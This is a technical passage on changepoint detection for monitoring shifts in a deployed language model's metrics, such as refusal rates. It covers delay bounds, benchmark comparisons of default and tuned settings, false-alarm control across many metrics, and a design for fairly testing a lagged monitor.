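No detector that keeps the false-alarm probability below δ can have an average delay much shorter than log(1/δ)/D, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation. The guaranteed delay has the same form as this bound, which is why Alami and colleagues call their detector optimal up to a constant. The constant is large for rare behaviour. For example, a shift from 4% to 10% gives 2Δ² = 0.0072 per prompt and D = 0.0335, so when η and δ are equal, the guaranteed delay is almost five times the theoretical minimum.

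The guarantees are also hard to use at realistic sample sizes. Alami and colleagues recommend η = 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the last restart, and use it in their experiments. Their false-alarm theorem requires a much smaller value. After 3,000 prompts with δ = 5%, η must be below about 2 in a billion, while 1/n is about 1 in 3,000. With η that small and 3,000 prompts before the change, the delay theorem covers only shifts of more than about 12 percentage points, so it doesn't guarantee detection of a rise from 4% to 10%. The detector may well find such a rise within days, but the operator would still have to set η by replaying quiet data.

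In simulations with η = 1/n, the restarted version was slightly faster than the original across a range of shift sizes, and the two gave almost the same results on a stream with several changes. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the theorems to data with more than two categories, such as answers, refusals and requests for clarification.

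### Default and tuned settings

Two independent benchmarks show how much the original method depends on its settings. Both report F1, which combines precision (the share of reported changes that are real) with recall (the share of real changes that the method reports). "Default" means the software's own settings, and "Oracle" means the settings that score best on each series, chosen with the real changes known.

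*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) compared 13 methods on 37 real series that people had marked by hand. On the single-variable series, the run-length method's average F1 was 0.66 with default settings and 0.89 with oracle settings, the highest of any method. With default settings, no method was significantly better than a baseline that always reported no changes, which scored 0.65. A robust version of the run-length method scored only 0.40, so a robust likelihood still needs calibration.

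*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on performance measurements from three large software systems. This task is closer to monitoring a deployed model, since engineers look for lasting changes in noisy results after each new version. On data from SAP's HANA database, the run-length method's precision was 62% with default settings, so about four in ten of the changes it reported were false. With oracle settings, its precision was 97%. Binary segmentation, a simple method that repeatedly splits a completed series in two, had the best default score overall.

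The oracle scores are upper limits, because Costa and colleagues tried 81 combinations of settings for the run-length method and kept the best for each series, which an operator can't do without knowing the changepoints in advance. The scores also don't measure the delay before an alarm, since both benchmarks compare the final list of changepoints with the human marks. Those marks are uncertain too, and the number of changepoints fell by 43.5% when Costa and colleagues counted only those that at least two experts had marked. A test with artificial shifts avoids this uncertainty because the true dates are known.

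### Watching 50 metrics at once

A threshold that works well for one metric can produce too many alarms across a dashboard. Suppose an operator tracks 50 metrics, each with an average run length to false alarm of 1,300 days. The expected number of false alarms per year is

50 × 365 / 1,300 ≈ 14,

or one every 26 days. This average is the same whether or not the metrics are correlated. Correlation makes the false alarms arrive in clusters.

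If 50 metrics are to raise only one false alarm a year in total, each needs an average run length of 50 × 365 = 18,250 days. On the panel, this means raising the probability threshold from 0.75 to about 0.975. In general, making false alarms 50 times rarer takes about log 50 = 3.9 more units of evidence. A shift from 4% to 10% provides that much evidence in little more than a day, but a shift from 4% to 5% takes about a month. Operators should therefore leave out metrics they would not act on.

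If several metrics usually move together, the operator can count a cluster of alarms as one event. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) controls the probability of at least one false alarm within a moving time window and sets the thresholds by simulation. An operator with 50 metrics could replay them all together, keeping each day's values side by side. This preserves the correlations between metrics and may allow lower thresholds than treating each metric separately.

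E-detectors offer a simpler correction, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The operator can average the 50 statistics and raise one alarm when the average reaches 1/α. This guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, no matter how the metrics are correlated. If only one metric changes, its statistic has to reach about 50/α, so the extra delay is the same as before. If an update moves all 50 metrics equally, there is no extra delay. The individual statistics then show which metrics contributed most.

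### A fair test of a lag

Calibration also allows a fair comparison between a lagged monitor and its alternatives. They must be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because almost any change that slows a monitor also makes it raise fewer false alarms. In the earlier calculations for the panel, a one-day lag with a threshold of 0.5 gives an average run length to false alarm of about 790 days and an average delay of 1.4 days. Without a lag, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.75 gives the same average run length and an interpolated delay of about 1.15 days. The lag therefore adds about a quarter of a day to the delay on clean data.

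A test on real data would start with quiet panels from a model whose weights and serving software the operator controls. The candidates would be the current probability with no lag, the lagged probability at several lags, a persistence rule, CUSUM and a robust likelihood, and all of them would process the same streams. The operator would tune every candidate to the same average run length, say 1,000 days, on one part of the data and check it on another. Estimating that run length with a standard error of about 7% takes 200 false alarms, or about 200,000 days of resampled data per candidate, which a computer can process quickly.

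Next, the operator inserts a shift at a random date in each held-out stream. To raise the refusal rate from 4% to 10%, the program can relabel each answered prompt as a refusal with probability 6.25%, since 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. Replacing the answers with those of another model version would be more realistic. Each stream should contain only one change. *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) points out that delay is ambiguous when a stream has several changes, because a detector may miss some of them, making it unclear which change an alarm belongs to.

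The delay runs from the first affected panel to the day the monitor raises the alarm. The date a lagged monitor assigns to the change is a separate result. Missed changes must also count toward the delay, or a monitor that finds only the easy ones will look fast. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) assigns a delay of 1,000 to every change that a detector fails to find within 1,000 observations. A cap of 60 or 90 days would make more sense for a daily panel.

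Every candidate runs on the same streams, so the operator can compare delays stream by stream, which removes much of the noise. If the differences in delay have a standard deviation of one day, about 200 streams are enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 days with 80% power.

The operator should run the test once on clean data and once with faults that last one, three and five days, at the frequency seen in practice. The second run should include faults in both the quiet data used to set the thresholds and the streams with shifts. Leaving them out would understate the lag's value, since its main purpose is to ignore short faults. The operator also has to decide in advance whether an update that the provider withdraws after three days counts as a fault or as a change worth detecting, because the same lag can look useful under one definition and harmful under the other.
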